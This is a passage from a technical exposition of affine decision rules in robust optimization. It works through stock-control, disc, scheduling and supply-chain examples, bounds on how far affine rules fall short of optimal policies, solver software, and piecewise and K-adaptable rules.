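An affine rule can also introduce uncertain data into a constraint that had none. An order limit such as 0 ≤ y₄ ≤ 100 contains only known numbers when y₄ is fixed, but it depends on three past demands when y₄ follows a rule. The duality steps still work in this case, but *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* warns that some nonlinear problems need more care. With conic quadratic constraints, for example, a static problem is tractable if the data in each constraint range over an ellipsoid. The affine version needs the whole uncertainty set to be an ellipsoid, because the rules can bring any of the data into any constraint.

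### A stock-control example

A shop starts with 1.5 units in stock. Each period it places an order, which arrives immediately, and then sells between 9 and 11 units. The stock at the end of each period must be between 0 and 3.

No fixed list of orders can guarantee this beyond the first period. If the first order is 10, the shop finishes that period with between 0.5 and 2.5 units. Total demand over two periods can be anything from 18 to 22, so the possible stock levels after two periods span 4 units whatever the orders were, but the allowed range is only 3 units wide. Two orders of 10, for example, leave between −0.5 and 3.5 units. The spread grows by 2 units every period.

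Now let the second order depend on the first period's demand, so that y₂ = z₂ + vu₁. The stock after two periods is

s₂ = 1.5 + y₁ + z₂ + (v − 1)u₁ − u₂.

Each demand can vary by 2 units, so s₂ spreads over 2|v − 1| + 2 units. This is at most 3 if v is between 0.5 and 1.5. The choice v = 1 removes u₁ from the formula altogether. With y₁ = 10 and z₂ = 0, the second order is simply what the shop sold in the first period, and

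s₂ = 11.5 − u₂,

which is between 0.5 and 2.5. If every later order also equals the previous period's sales, the stock after period t is 11.5 − uₜ, so it stays between 0.5 and 2.5 for ever.

A solver would use the weights λ to verify the upper limit of 3. The box consists of the four inequalities u₁ ≤ 11, −u₁ ≤ −9, u₂ ≤ 11 and −u₂ ≤ −9. Under the rule, the only uncertain term in s₂ is −u₂. A weight of 1 on −u₂ ≤ −9 and 0 on the others gives s₂ ≤ 11.5 − 9 = 2.5, so the limit holds. For two fixed orders of 10, the uncertain part is −u₁ − u₂. The best weights are 1 on both −u₁ ≤ −9 and −u₂ ≤ −9 and 0 on the others, which give s₂ ≤ 21.5 − 18 = 3.5. No weights give a smaller upper bound, so the plan violates the limit in the worst case.

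The shop's rule brings the stock back up to 11.5 before each period's sales. Delage and Iancu note that ordering up to a target level is optimal in a standard inventory model where each period's demand varies independently within an interval. If order size is limited, the shop orders up to the target or as close to it as the limit allows.

Affine rules can also satisfy the stock equation from the previous section, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + yₜ − uₜ. When the stock levels are also affine functions of demand, the equation holds for all demands if the constants and the coefficients of each demand match on both sides.

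### Why the result is a safe upper bound

An affine rule that satisfies the rewritten constraints satisfies the original ones for every u in the set. The decision maker can carry it out, and its worst-case cost is a genuine guarantee. A more complicated rule might cost less, so the affine optimum is an upper bound on the true adjustable optimum. It is also never worse than the static optimum, because setting V to zero gives a static plan. Hence

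adjustable optimum ≤ affine optimum ≤ static optimum.

In some inventory problems the affine optimum equals the adjustable one, even though the best response in every situation is not affine.

*The Decision Rule Approach to Optimization under Uncertainty* contrasts decision rules, which simplify the decisions and leave the uncertainty intact, with methods that simplify the uncertainty by dividing the possible data into a grid or a list of cases. A robust plan that only has to work at selected points may fail between them, and its computed worst-case cost may be too low. With affine rules, the computed worst-case cost may be too high but never too low.

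The upper bound can be infinite. Delage and Iancu point out that there may be no affine rule that satisfies the constraints, even when another policy has a finite worst-case cost. For example, let u₁ and u₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and suppose a single wait-and-see decision must satisfy

|u₁ + u₂| ≤ y ≤ 2 − |u₁ − u₂|.

Each absolute value stands for two linear constraints, and y has a fixed coefficient in all of them. The rule y = |u₁ + u₂| always satisfies the constraints, because the two absolute values add up to twice the larger of |u₁| and |u₂|, which is at most 2.

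However, no affine rule works. The constraints force y to be 2 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 at the other two corners. At the midpoint of two points, an affine function equals the average of its values at those points. Both pairs of corners have midpoint (0, 0), so y would have to be both 2 and 0 there.

### What goes wrong without fixed recourse

Suppose an investor decides how much of an asset to buy after seeing last year's return, while next year's return is still uncertain. The value of the holding is next year's return multiplied by the amount bought. If an affine rule sets that amount based on last year's return, the two returns are multiplied together, and the constraints become quadratic in the uncertain data u.

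The two-variable problem from the previous section shows why this matters. It asks for the smallest x₁ such that x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1 and x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂ for every ζ between 0 and ρ. With the rule x₂ = z + vζ, the second constraint becomes

x₁ ≥ 2z + (2v − z)ζ − vζ².

The best response, x₂ = ½ζx₁ + 1, happens to be affine in ζ, so restricting the search to affine rules loses nothing here. The constraint, however, is not affine in ζ, so checking it only at the endpoints ζ = 0 and ζ = ρ is not enough. For ρ = 0.9, the worst case found earlier, ζ ≈ 0.59, lies inside the interval and requires x₁ to be at least 2.41, while the endpoints require only 2 and about 2.18.

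A solver can easily find such a maximum when only one number is unknown, but with many unknowns it may have to maximise a quadratic function over a box, which is intractable in general. Delage and Iancu report that Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed approximations for such problems, using tools from control theory.

### Turning quadratic rules into affine ones

A quadratic rule y = z + vu + wu² is affine in the pair (u, u²), so we can treat u² as additional data and apply the affine method to the pair. The same approach works for rules built from sines, absolute values or any other chosen functions, as long as the unknown coefficients only multiply these functions. Piecewise rules with fixed breakpoints are an important case.

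The following example from *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* shows what there is to gain. The data (u₁, u₂) lie in a disc of radius 1. The aim is to minimise a here-and-now decision x, and a wait-and-see decision y must satisfy

y ≥ |u₁| and x ≥ y + |3u₁ + 4u₂|/5.

The best response is y = |u₁|, which makes x = 1.79 sufficient. An affine rule can't improve on the static optimum of 2. The rule must be at least 1 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so it is also at least 1 at the centre. Its values at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) average to its value at the centre, so it is at least 1 at one or both of these points. The term |3u₁ + 4u₂|/5 equals 1 at both, so x must be at least 2.

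The quadratic rule y = (1 + u₁²)/2 does almost as well as the best response. It always satisfies the first constraint, because (1 + u₁²)/2 − |u₁| equals (1 − |u₁|)²/2, which is never negative. Maximising the right-hand side of the second constraint over the disc shows that x = 1.80 is enough to satisfy it.

Enlarging the data makes the problem larger, since 24 unknown numbers have 300 squares and products. The main difficulty, though, is describing the new uncertainty set. If u lies between −1 and 1, the possible pairs (u, u²) form an arc of a parabola, which is not convex. Because the constraints are affine in the enlarged data, they hold on the arc exactly when they hold on its convex hull, so the hull can replace the arc. The hull is the region between the arc and the straight line joining its ends, or all pairs (u, w) with u² ≤ w ≤ 1.

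With many unknowns, the hull may have no tractable description. For a box and all pairwise products, *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* reports that the resulting problem is intractable in general, since checking a single constraint can again mean maximising an arbitrary quadratic function over the box. The problem is much easier for an ellipsoid. When the data u lie in a ball of radius 1, let the matrix W stand for all the products uᵢuⱼ. The hull is then the set of pairs (u, W) for which W − uu′ is positive semidefinite (the matrix analogue of nonnegative) and the diagonal entries of W sum to at most 1. A linear problem with quadratic rules over this set becomes a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle.

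The same technique can help when recourse is not fixed. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that affine rules then give constraints that are affine in the enlarged data, and that such linear problems remain tractable if the original uncertainty set is an ellipsoid.

On a box, adding only squared terms to an affine rule keeps the problem tractable, but it brings no improvement when recourse is fixed. Any rule that is a sum of separate functions of each unknown can be replaced by an affine one, using the straight line through each function's values at the two ends of its interval. The constraints are then affine, so they need checking only at the corners of the box, where the old and new rules agree. Products of different unknowns can improve on an affine rule, but they make the problem intractable.

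If the hull is intractable, one can replace it with a set that contains it and has a simple description. The resulting plan is still safe because it withstands everything in the hull, but its guaranteed cost may be higher than necessary.

### Software

Current software automates much of this work. *PyROS Pyomo RO Solver* (2026) describes a free Python tool that takes an ordinary optimization model and an uncertainty set, and builds static, affine or quadratic decision rules for the second-stage decisions. PyROS also accepts nonconvex problems and equations with uncertain data. It replaces the duality steps with a cutting-set algorithm, which solves the problem for a few scenarios, searches the uncertainty set for a scenario in which the solution violates a constraint, adds that scenario to the list, and repeats until it finds no more violations.

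*Joint Production-Inventory*, a worked example for another Python package, RSOME, uses a problem from the 2004 paper that introduced affine rules. Three factories supply one warehouse for 24 periods. Demand in each period can differ from a seasonal forecast by up to 20%, and the warehouse must always hold between 500 and 2,000 units. One line of code declares that production follows affine rules, and a short loop specifies which past demands each rule can use.

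The rules for the 72 production amounts have 900 coefficients. By the formula above, the linear program has at most about 10,300 unknowns, including the weights, and RSOME solves it in about one second. The guaranteed cost is 44,273.

No fixed production plan could meet the same limits. After four periods, forecast errors of 20% can put the highest and lowest possible stock levels nearly 1,900 units apart, and the warehouse allows a range of only 1,500. LROPT's *Robust Production* computes a fixed plan for the same factories, but with a warehouse that may hold from 300 to 10,000 units. The plan needs almost all of that space because the possible stock levels span 9,600 units by the last period. It costs about 43,670 whatever the demand.

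Many affine rules can have the same worst-case cost, so RSOME solves the problem a second time, following a method that Frans de Ruiter and colleagues published in 2016. The second run minimises the cost at the forecast demand while keeping the worst-case cost at or below 44,273. The resulting rule costs 35,077 if the forecast is correct.

### Limiting the number of coefficients

When every decision can use the whole history, the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of periods. Large models sometimes set more of V to zero than non-anticipativity requires. *Robust Optimization for Green Ammonia Production* (Zhu, Bohafid and colleagues, 2026) does this in a model of a planned solar- and wind-powered ammonia plant in Morocco. The unknown data are the hourly errors in the solar and wind forecasts. The decisions are 21 flows and storage levels for each hour, such as the electricity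 going to each part of the plant and the hydrogen going into storage.

In stage-wise rules, each decision depends only on the two forecast errors for its own hour. In the tests, each plan covers 12 hours and has 252 decisions and 24 forecast errors. A full matrix V would have 6,048 entries, while the stage-wise version has 504. For T hours, the number of coefficients in the stage-wise version grows in proportion to T instead of T².

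Zhu and colleagues use an ellipsoid cut off by a box as their uncertainty set, since the output of a solar panel or turbine can't fall below zero or exceed its capacity. They chose a set that links the hours because waiting does not improve the guarantee when uncertainty is constraint-wise. Each robust constraint contains a square root from the ellipsoid and a list of weights from the box.

A stage-wise rule can't compensate in one hour for a shortfall in an earlier one. The model partly makes up for this by recalculating the plan every six hours from the actual battery and hydrogen levels, which reflect all earlier errors.

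## How close affine rules come to the best possible policy

Affine rules are older than robust optimization. *On the Optimality of Affine Decision Rules in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Georghiou, Tsoukalas and Wiesemann, 2021) traces them to a 1958 paper by Charnes and colleagues on scheduling heating oil production. Researchers in stochastic programming then largely neglected them, because the rules are suboptimal even in well-structured problems and it was hard to find a useful bound on the loss relative to the best policy. Later work identified problems in which affine rules are optimal, bounded the loss in others, and found ways to estimate it for individual problems.

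### Simplex-shaped uncertainty sets

A simplex is a shape with one more corner than it has dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. With n unknown numbers, an affine rule has n + 1 coefficients for each decision, exactly enough to give the decision any chosen value at each of the n + 1 corners of a simplex.

Affine rules are optimal in two-stage problems with fixed recourse when the uncertainty set is a simplex and the other data are affine in the unknown numbers. An affine rule can match the best policy at every corner of the simplex, so it satisfies every constraint there. Under this rule, each constraint is affine in the unknown numbers, so it also holds at every mixture of corners, and these mixtures make up the whole simplex. The same argument shows that the rule's worst-case cost is no higher than the best policy's.

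Suppose u₁ and u₂ are nonnegative and total at most 1, and the cost is a wait-and-see decision y that must be at least |u₁ − u₂|. The best response is 0 at the corner (0, 0) and 1 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). The affine rule that matches these three values is y = u₁ + u₂, which is never below |u₁ − u₂|. Both policies have a worst-case cost of 1. But when u₁ and u₂ are both ½, the affine rule gives y = 1, while the best response is 0.

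*On the Optimality of Affine Policies for Budgeted Uncertainty Sets* (El Housni and Goyal, 2018) credits the simplex result to Dimitris Bertsimas and Vineet Goyal. As the previous section explained, affine rules on a box do as well as any rule that is a sum of separate functions, one for each unknown number. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* proves the same for sets made of several independent simplexes, where the sum has one function for each simplex. The best policy may not be such a sum, so affine rules can still do worse than the best policy.

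### Inventory problems with independent demands

In some multistage problems, affine rules are optimal on a box too. Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo (2009), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Multi-stage Robust Optimization*, proved this for systems whose state is a single number. In an inventory problem, the state is the stock level, and yₜ and uₜ are the order and the demand in period t. The theorem assumes that:

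- each demand lies in its own interval, whatever the other demands are;
- each order must lie between fixed limits;
- ordering has a constant, nonnegative cost per unit;
- the stock at the end of each period has a convex cost, which grows without limit as the stock moves far in either direction;
- the aim is to minimise the total cost in the worst case.

The model can also include limits on the stock, as long as some policy can meet them, because violating a limit can count as an infinite cost.

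The best policy is again to order up to a target level within the limits. The order quantity is a function of the stock with three straight pieces, so it is generally not affine. An affine rule can still have the same worst-case cost.

Consider a shop that starts with no stock and orders 3 units for the first week, in which demand is between 0 and 4. It then orders at most 2 units for the second week, in which demand is between 1 and 3. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the only cost is 1 for each unit left over or missing at the end. The shop would like to start the second week with 2 units, so the best second order is u₁ − 1, cut off at 0 and 2. The affine rule y₂ = u₁/2 orders different amounts in between:

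| First week's demand | Best order | Worst final cost | Affine order | Worst final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both policies guarantee a cost of at most 2, and no other first order would improve on this. If the shop fixes both orders in advance, it can guarantee only 3. The affine rule therefore achieves the full worst-case benefit of waiting, but it costs up to 0.5 more than the other policy when demand is moderate.

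The proof by Bertsimas and colleagues works forward in time, unlike most arguments in dynamic programming. Suppose affine rules determine the first k orders, and affine functions of demand replace the stock costs so far. The total cost to date and the current stock are then both affine in the k past demands. Those demands fill a box with 2ᵏ corners, but the possible pairs of cost and stock fill only a polygon with at most 2k corners. The future cost is a convex function of the stock, so the worst case lies at one of the polygon's corners. Only the corners on its high-cost side matter, and there are at most k + 1 of them.

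The rule for the next order also has k + 1 coefficients, a constant and one for each past demand. Bertsimas and colleagues choose them in two steps:

1. Matching: they find which of the corners can still be the worst case after the best policy has placed its order. At those corners, the affine rule must order the same amount as the best policy.
2. Alignment: they use the remaining coefficients to place the other corners on straight lines between the matched ones. A convex cost is highest at the end of a line, so these corners can't create a new worst case.

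The affine rule's largest and smallest orders both occur at corners where it matches the best policy. The best policy stays within the order limits at those corners, so the affine rule stays within them everywhere. In the shop example, the first demand has two extreme values and the rule has two coefficients, so matching the best policy at both extremes gives u₁/2.

A similar construction replaces each stock cost with an affine function of demand that is never below it, without raising the worst-case total cost. If the stock costs are piecewise affine, a single linear program therefore finds an optimal policy, and its number of variables and constraints grows with the square of the number of periods. The affine rule uses all past demands. An optimal policy can be written using only the current stock, but including past demands allows a simpler formula. Bertsimas and colleagues report that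 simple counterexamples exist if their assumptions change slightly.

An optimal affine rule can often have many coefficients equal to zero. In *On the Sparsity of Optimal Linear Decision Rules in Robust Optimization*, Lu and Sturt (2022) studied the problem of several factories and one warehouse from the previous section. With E factories and T periods, the rules have ½ET(T + 1) coefficients, but if an optimal affine rule exists, there is one with at most 2 + 8E + 10T + 6ET nonzero coefficients. For 5 factories and 240 periods, at most 9,642 of the 144,600 coefficients need to be nonzero. This result concerns only affine rules, so it doesn't imply that they match the best policy in that problem. Using this sparsity, Lu and Sturt found rules within 1% of the affine optimum 32 times faster than leading solvers.

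### Costs that rise together

Iancu, Sharma and Sviridenko (2013), in *Supermodularity and Affine Policies in Dynamic Robust Optimization*, give broader conditions under which affine rules are optimal. They rely on supermodularity. A cost is supermodular if raising one unknown number adds at least as much when the others are high as when they are low. Formally, for any two points a and b,

f(max(a, b)) + f(min(a, b)) ≥ f(a) + f(b),

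where the maximum and minimum are taken coordinate by coordinate. Any convex function of total demand has this property, which is one link with the inventory theorem.

On a unit square, for example, let f = max(u₁ + u₂ − 1, 0), the shortage when a shop has one unit in stock. Then f is 1 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the other corners. The affine function u₂ equals f at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and is above it at (0, 1). More generally, on a unit cube with n dimensions, start at the corner where every coordinate is 0 and change the coordinates to 1, one at a time. The n + 1 corners on this path form a simplex. The affine function that equals a supermodular cost at these corners is at least as large as the cost at every other corner and, if the cost is also convex, everywhere in the cube.

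The convex cost |u₁ − u₂| is not supermodular, since it is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but 1 at the other two corners of the unit square. An affine function that is at least 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) is also at least 1 at the centre, so it can't be 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). It would have to be 0 at both points on the path from one to the other.

Iancu and colleagues show that affine rules are optimal under certain conditions. The worst-case future costs, as computed by dynamic programming, must be convex and supermodular in the unknown data. The corners of the uncertainty set must be corners of the unit cube and form a lattice, meaning that the coordinate-wise maximum and minimum of any two of them are also corners of the set. One further technical condition must hold. Georghiou and colleagues note that these conditions cover some two-level supply chains, in which the company first invests in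 storage capacity.

Affine rules are also optimal for some problems with budget sets. Georghiou and colleagues cite a class of inventory problems studied by Amir Ardestani-Jaafari and Erick Delage, and a two-stage model of a medical supply chain with a tree network.

### Rules that are best for every outcome

Most of these theorems concern only the worst case. Georghiou and colleagues found conditions under which an affine rule is the best response to every possible outcome, so that it also minimises the average cost. Their results, in a version revised in 2025, apply to two-stage problems with fixed recourse and make no assumption about the shape of the uncertainty set. At some optimal here-and-now decision, four conditions must hold:

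- Raising a wait-and-see decision never lowers the cost.
- The lower limits on these decisions are affine in the data.
- All other constraints on them are upper limits with nonnegative coefficients.
- One fixed group of lower limits, with as many limits as there are decisions, makes all the other lower limits redundant whatever the data. The matrix of this group must have an inverse with no negative entries.

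The best response is then to meet every limit in the group exactly. The decisions therefore solve a system of linear equations with fixed coefficients and right-hand sides that are affine in the data, so the decisions are affine in the data too. Typically, the first decision depends only on the data, the second on the data and the first decision, and so on.

For example, suppose every shop in a delivery network gets each product from exactly one place. Each link then carries the total demand of the shops beyond it, which is an affine function of demand. If instead a shop with demand u can take up to 5 units by a cheap route and the rest by a more expensive one, the cheap route carries min(u, 5), which no affine rule matches for every u.

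Georghiou and colleagues used 10,000 random networks, each with one product, 15 locations and 5 warehouses, to test how much restricting a company to single suppliers raises its costs. Extra links reduced the cost by about 3.5% on average, and by less when the objective gave more weight to bad outcomes.

The fourth condition fails when different lower limits matter for different data. Suppose y must be at least ½ − u and at least 0, where u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best response is max(½ − u, 0), which averages 1/8. An affine rule must be at least ½ at u = 0 and at least 0 at u = 1, so its average is at least 1/4, twice as much. The worst-case value is ½ in both cases, so comparing only the guarantees would not reveal this loss.

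Georghiou and colleagues prove by counterexample that affine rules can be suboptimal if any one of the four conditions is dropped. However, affine rules are sometimes optimal even when all four fail.

### A loss on a disc

In the disc example from the previous section, affine rules guarantee only 2, the same as a static plan, while the best policy does better. The constraints were

y ≥ |u₁| and x ≥ y + |3u₁ + 4u₂|/5.

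The smallest x that the best policy can guarantee is the maximum of |u₁| + |3u₁ + 4u₂|/5 over the unit disc. When u₁ and 3u₁ + 4u₂ are both positive, the sum is 1.6u₁ + 0.8u₂. Its maximum over the disc is the length of the vector (1.6, 0.8), which is 4/√5, or about 1.789. The worst data are u ≈ (0.89, 0.45) and the opposite point, where both terms are negative. The sum is smaller when the terms have opposite signs.

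The affine rule can't beat the static plan here because the problem stays the same when both unknown numbers change sign. So if the rule y = z + v·u works with some x, the rule y = z − v·u works with the same x. Their average, the constant y = z, also works because the constraints are convex in y. Affine rules therefore do no better than static plans in any problem with this symmetry.

Whether they also lose something compared with the best policy depends on the shape of the set. Keeping the same constraints and replacing the disc with the square |u₁|, |u₂| ≤ 1 or the diamond |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1 gives the following guarantees:

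| Uncertainty set | Best policy | Affine rule | Static plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Disc | 1.79 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diamond | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

On the square, both terms can reach their maximum at the corner (1, 1), so waiting has no value. The disc and the diamond have no such point, and only a nonlinear rule takes advantage of this. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* shows that rules that may treat positive and negative values of each unknown differently recover the full 1.789 on the disc.

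*A Scenario Approach for Estimating the Suboptimality of Linear Decision Rules*, by Hadjiyiannis, Goulart and Kuhn, examines a similar loss in a scheduling problem. Two jobs run one after the other, and job i takes max(uᵢ, 1 − uᵢ), where the data (u₁, u₂) lie in a disc of radius ½ centred on (½, ½). The two jobs can't both take the full unit of time, so the project never takes longer than 1 + 1/√2, or about 1.71. With affine rules for the finishing times, the guaranteed upper bound on the project's duration is 2.

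### How large the loss can be

Most general limits on the loss concern two-stage covering problems, in which the decisions must satisfy

Ax + By ≥ h for every h in the uncertainty set.

Here h is a list of m nonnegative demands, and only h is uncertain. The costs, the wait-and-see decisions y and the entries of B are all nonnegative. Bertsimas and Goyal proved that if the here-and-now decisions need only be nonnegative, the affine optimum is at most a constant times √m times the adjustable optimum. El Housni and Goyal report that some problems reach this bound, up to a constant factor. By comparison, a static plan can cost up to m times as much as the best policy.

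A short argument shows where √m comes from when each demand is between 0 and 1 and their total is at most k. There are two simple ways to build a plan from the best policy:

- Combine responses. Let y⁽ⁱ⁾ be the best response when demand i is 1 and the others are 0, and y⁽⁰⁾ the best response to no demand. Multiply the here-and-now decisions by k and respond with Σ hᵢy⁽ⁱ⁾ + (k − Σ hᵢ)y⁽⁰⁾. This rule is affine, covers every demand, and costs at most k times the adjustable optimum.
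- Scale up a static plan. The best policy can handle the case in which every demand is k/m. Multiplying that plan by m/k covers a full unit of every demand, at a cost of at most m/k times the adjustable optimum.

The better of the two plans costs at most min(k, m/k) times the adjustable optimum, which is never more than √m times. With m = 100 demands, the bound is 2 when k is 2 or 50, and 10 when k is 10. Both plans multiply the here-and-now decisions, which would be impossible if those decisions had upper limits.

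The possible loss is smaller for budget sets than this argument implies. El Housni and Goyal prove that for these sets the affine optimum is at most a constant times log n/log log n times the adjustable optimum, where n is the number of wait-and-see decisions. The ratio log n/log log n is about 3 for n = 100 and just over 5 for n = 1,000,000. Their result covers any set that keeps each demand between 0 and 1 and limits a single weighted sum of the demands. It also allows upper limits and other linear constraints on the here-and-now decisions.

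To prove this, El Housni and Goyal split the demands into cheap and expensive ones, using a threshold that depends on the optimal cost. The affine rule responds in proportion to the cheap demands, and a static plan covers the rest. This also gives a faster algorithm, because most of the coefficients are no longer free. On problems with 200 constraints and 200 decisions, computing the best affine rule took over an hour on average, while the faster method took under two minutes and produced a solution whose cost was within 15% of the best affine rule's.

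No efficient algorithm can do much better in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT problems of size n cannot be solved in 2^O(√n) time. Under that assumption, Uriel Feige and colleagues showed that computing the adjustable optimum to within a factor that grows more slowly than log n/log log n is intractable, even with equal weights and matrices that contain only zeros and ones. Affine rules therefore give the best efficient worst-case approximation for this class, up to a constant factor. A more elaborate method can still do better on many individual problems.

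The limits weaken when several budgets apply at once:

| Uncertainty set | Limit on the loss, up to a constant | Condition on here-and-now decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One budget | log n/log log n | Any linear constraints |
| Separate budgets for separate groups of demands | log² n/log log n | Any linear constraints |
| L overlapping budgets that treat all demands alike | log L · log n/log log n | Decisions can be scaled up |
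| Any L overlapping budgets | L · log n/log log n | Decisions can be scaled up |

All four limits require the entries of B to be nonnegative. El Housni and Goyal construct problems with entries of −1, 0 and 1 in which the loss has no upper limit, even with a single budget. Such matrices arise whenever goods move between places, since a shipment adds to one stock and subtracts from another. The limits therefore don't cover many problems in facility location and production planning. Affine rules can still be optimal when some coefficients are negative. The inventory theorem allows costs for both surplus and shortage, and affine rules are optimal there because the state is a single number and the demands are independent.

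### Estimating the loss on a given problem

A worst-case limit can be far too pessimistic for a particular problem. The affine optimum is an upper bound on the adjustable optimum, so the gap between it and a lower bound on the adjustable optimum would show the most that an affine rule could be losing.

Dual decision rules provide one. In a linear program, the dual problem attaches a nonnegative price to each constraint, and any valid set of prices gives a lower bound on the optimal cost. With uncertain data, each price can itself be a function of the data. Optimising over all such functions is intractable, but limiting them to affine functions gives a tractable problem and a valid, though possibly weaker, bound. Hence

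bound from affine prices ≤ adjustable optimum ≤ affine optimum.

If the two outer values are close, a more complicated rule can improve the result only a little. Daniel Kuhn and colleagues developed this method for stochastic programs, where the data have known probabilities. In a robust problem, the modeller has to choose a distribution on the uncertainty set. The relaxed problem requires the constraints to hold only on average, under several weightings of the data. Every distribution gives a valid bound, but some give much better bounds than others. Hadjiyiannis and colleagues prove that finding the best distribution is as hard as solving the adjustable problem itself.

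A lower bound on the worst-case cost of the best possible policy can be computed from a few scenarios instead of a distribution. Solving the affine problem identifies at most m + 1 scenarios that determine its worst-case cost, where m is the number of constraints. Solving the adjustable problem for these scenarios alone, with a separate response to each, gives the bound.

On the disc, the scenarios that force the affine rule up to 2 are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and their opposites. Free to respond to each one separately, the decision maker needs only x = 1.6. The true optimum must therefore be between 1.6 and 2. Adding the scenario (0.89, 0.45) raises the lower bound to 1.789, which is exact, but in general finding such a scenario is intractable. For the two-job project, the bounds turned out as follows:

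| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Affine prices, uniform distribution on the disc | 1.25 |
| Affine prices, uniform distribution on the selected scenarios | 1.40 |
| Adjustable problem for the selected scenarios | 1.50 |
| True adjustable optimum | 1.71 |
| Affine optimum | 2.00 |

If the scenarios are the corners of a simplex, that alone is enough to make affine rules optimal, because an affine rule can match the best response at each corner. This guarantee does not apply to the four scenarios on the disc, which are not the corners of a simplex because the two opposite pairs have the same midpoint.

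Hadjiyiannis and colleagues also measured the loss on 1,000 random problems for each of three shapes of uncertainty set (boxes, diamonds and balls). Each problem had 16 constraints, 16 unknown numbers and 5 wait-and-see decisions. The √m limit suggests that an affine rule's objective value could be up to four times that of the best policy. For boxes and diamonds, they could find the true optimum by checking every corner, and affine rules were only 7% worse than the optimum on average. The scenario method gave an average estimated loss of 10% and identified 99.6% of the cases in which affine rules were exactly optimal. With affine prices and a uniform distribution over the set, the estimate was 46%. For balls, the scenario method gave an estimated loss of 19%, which is an upper limit because the true optimum was unknown.

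These bounds compare guarantees, so they don't show whether a rule is wasteful when the data are favourable. *Connecting Extreme-Point Generation and Decision Rules in Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Qi and Yang, 2026) describes a test for this in problems with fixed recourse. Once the here-and-now decisions are fixed, the lowest second-stage cost is the maximum of a finite number of affine functions of the data, one for each corner of the dual problem's feasible set. The paper's algorithm adds these functions one at a time until it has the exact cost for every outcome. The modeller can then check whether an affine or piecewise affine rule achieves that cost throughout the uncertainty set. In the paper's experiments, computing the exact cost for every outcome took more of these functions than finding the best here-and-now decision.

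## Yes-or-no decisions, piecewise rules and exact methods

Many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to open a depot or start up a machine. A variable y, equal to 0 or 1, represents each such decision. If the decision is here-and-now, the robust problem becomes a mixed-integer program, and affine rules can still determine all later decisions. Ardestani-Jaafari and Delage use this approach in *The Value of Flexibility in Robust Location-Transportation Problems* for a company that chooses its sites immediately and plans its deliveries after orders arrive.

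Affine rules fail when the yes-or-no decision itself can be made after the uncertainty is revealed. Suppose a company sees a demand u between 0 and 10 and then decides whether to open a second depot. An affine rule that gives 0 at u = 0 and 1 at u = 10 gives ½ at u = 5, which is not a valid decision. The only affine rules that equal 0 or 1 over the whole interval are constants, so the company would have to decide in advance. The same happens with any convex uncertainty set, because the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. If demand could only be 0 or 10, the rule u/10 would work.

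The company could round the rule's value, opening the depot whenever z + vu is at least ½. The decision would then no longer be linear in z and v, so the duality steps used for affine rules would not apply.

### Piecewise affine rules

A piecewise affine rule uses different coefficients in different parts of the uncertainty set. In the delivery example of the previous section, a shop with demand u takes min(u, 5) units by a cheap route, which no affine rule can match. If u lies between 0 and 10, a rule with a breakpoint at 5 can be computed as follows:

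1. Split the demand into two parts, u = a + b, where a is the part up to 5 and b is the rest.
2. Find the possible pairs (a, b). As demand rises from 0 to 10, the pair moves from (0, 0) to (5, 0) and then to (5, 5).
3. Replace this bent path with its convex hull, the triangle 0 ≤ b ≤ a ≤ 5.
4. Compute an affine rule in a and b over the triangle. The rule y = a is the one the shop needs.

Ardestani-Jaafari and Delage put the breakpoint at the demand forecast, so a delivery can respond differently above and below it. For example, a site can deliver a fixed share of demand up to the forecast and nothing extra beyond it, which leaves capacity for other customers.

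More pieces don't always improve the guarantee. When the uncertainty set is a box and recourse is fixed, a sum of separate piecewise functions of each unknown number does no better than an affine rule, as explained earlier. In *Designing Tractable Piecewise Affine Policies for Multi-Stage Adjustable Robust Optimization*, Thomä, Walther and Schiffer (2023) similarly prove that, for multistage covering problems with nonnegative demands, a standard method of splitting the data at breakpoints gives the same guarantee as affine rules.

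Thomä and colleagues build their own piecewise rules by replacing the uncertainty set with a simpler one that dominates it, meaning that for every list of demands in the original set, the new set contains a list in which every demand is at least as large. A plan for the larger demands also covers the original ones. The new set has few corners, so a linear program can find a response for each, with extra constraints that keep the policy non-anticipative.

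The resulting cost is at most a constant times √m times the adjustable optimum, where m is the number of unknown demands. Thomä and colleagues describe this as the first such bound for multistage problems with general uncertainty sets. Their rules were often about as good as affine rules or better, and took far less time to compute. However, they prove that affine rules are always at least as good as theirs on budget sets.

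For a yes-or-no decision, the rule must be constant on each piece. One can divide each unknown number's range into intervals and choose 0 or 1 for every combination of intervals, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten unknown numbers with three intervals each give 59,049 combinations.

### Preparing a few complete plans

K-adaptability limits the number of plans instead. The decision maker prepares K complete second-stage plans, y₁ to y_K, and uses the best one once the data are known. The problem is

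min over x and y₁, …, y_K of { c·x + max over u in U of [ min over k of q·y_k ] },

where the inner minimum considers only the plans that satisfy Tx + Wy_k ≤ h(u). At least one plan must therefore work for every u. With K = 1 this is the static problem.

Suppose an ambulance must reach a hospital by one of three roads. Each road normally takes 20 minutes, and roadworks can add delays totalling at most 12 minutes across the three. The ambulance service learns the delays before departure, but its drivers must know the chosen routes well.

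- With one prepared route, all the delay can fall on it, and the guarantee is 32 minutes.
- With two, the worst case is a delay of 6 minutes on each, and the guarantee is 26 minutes.
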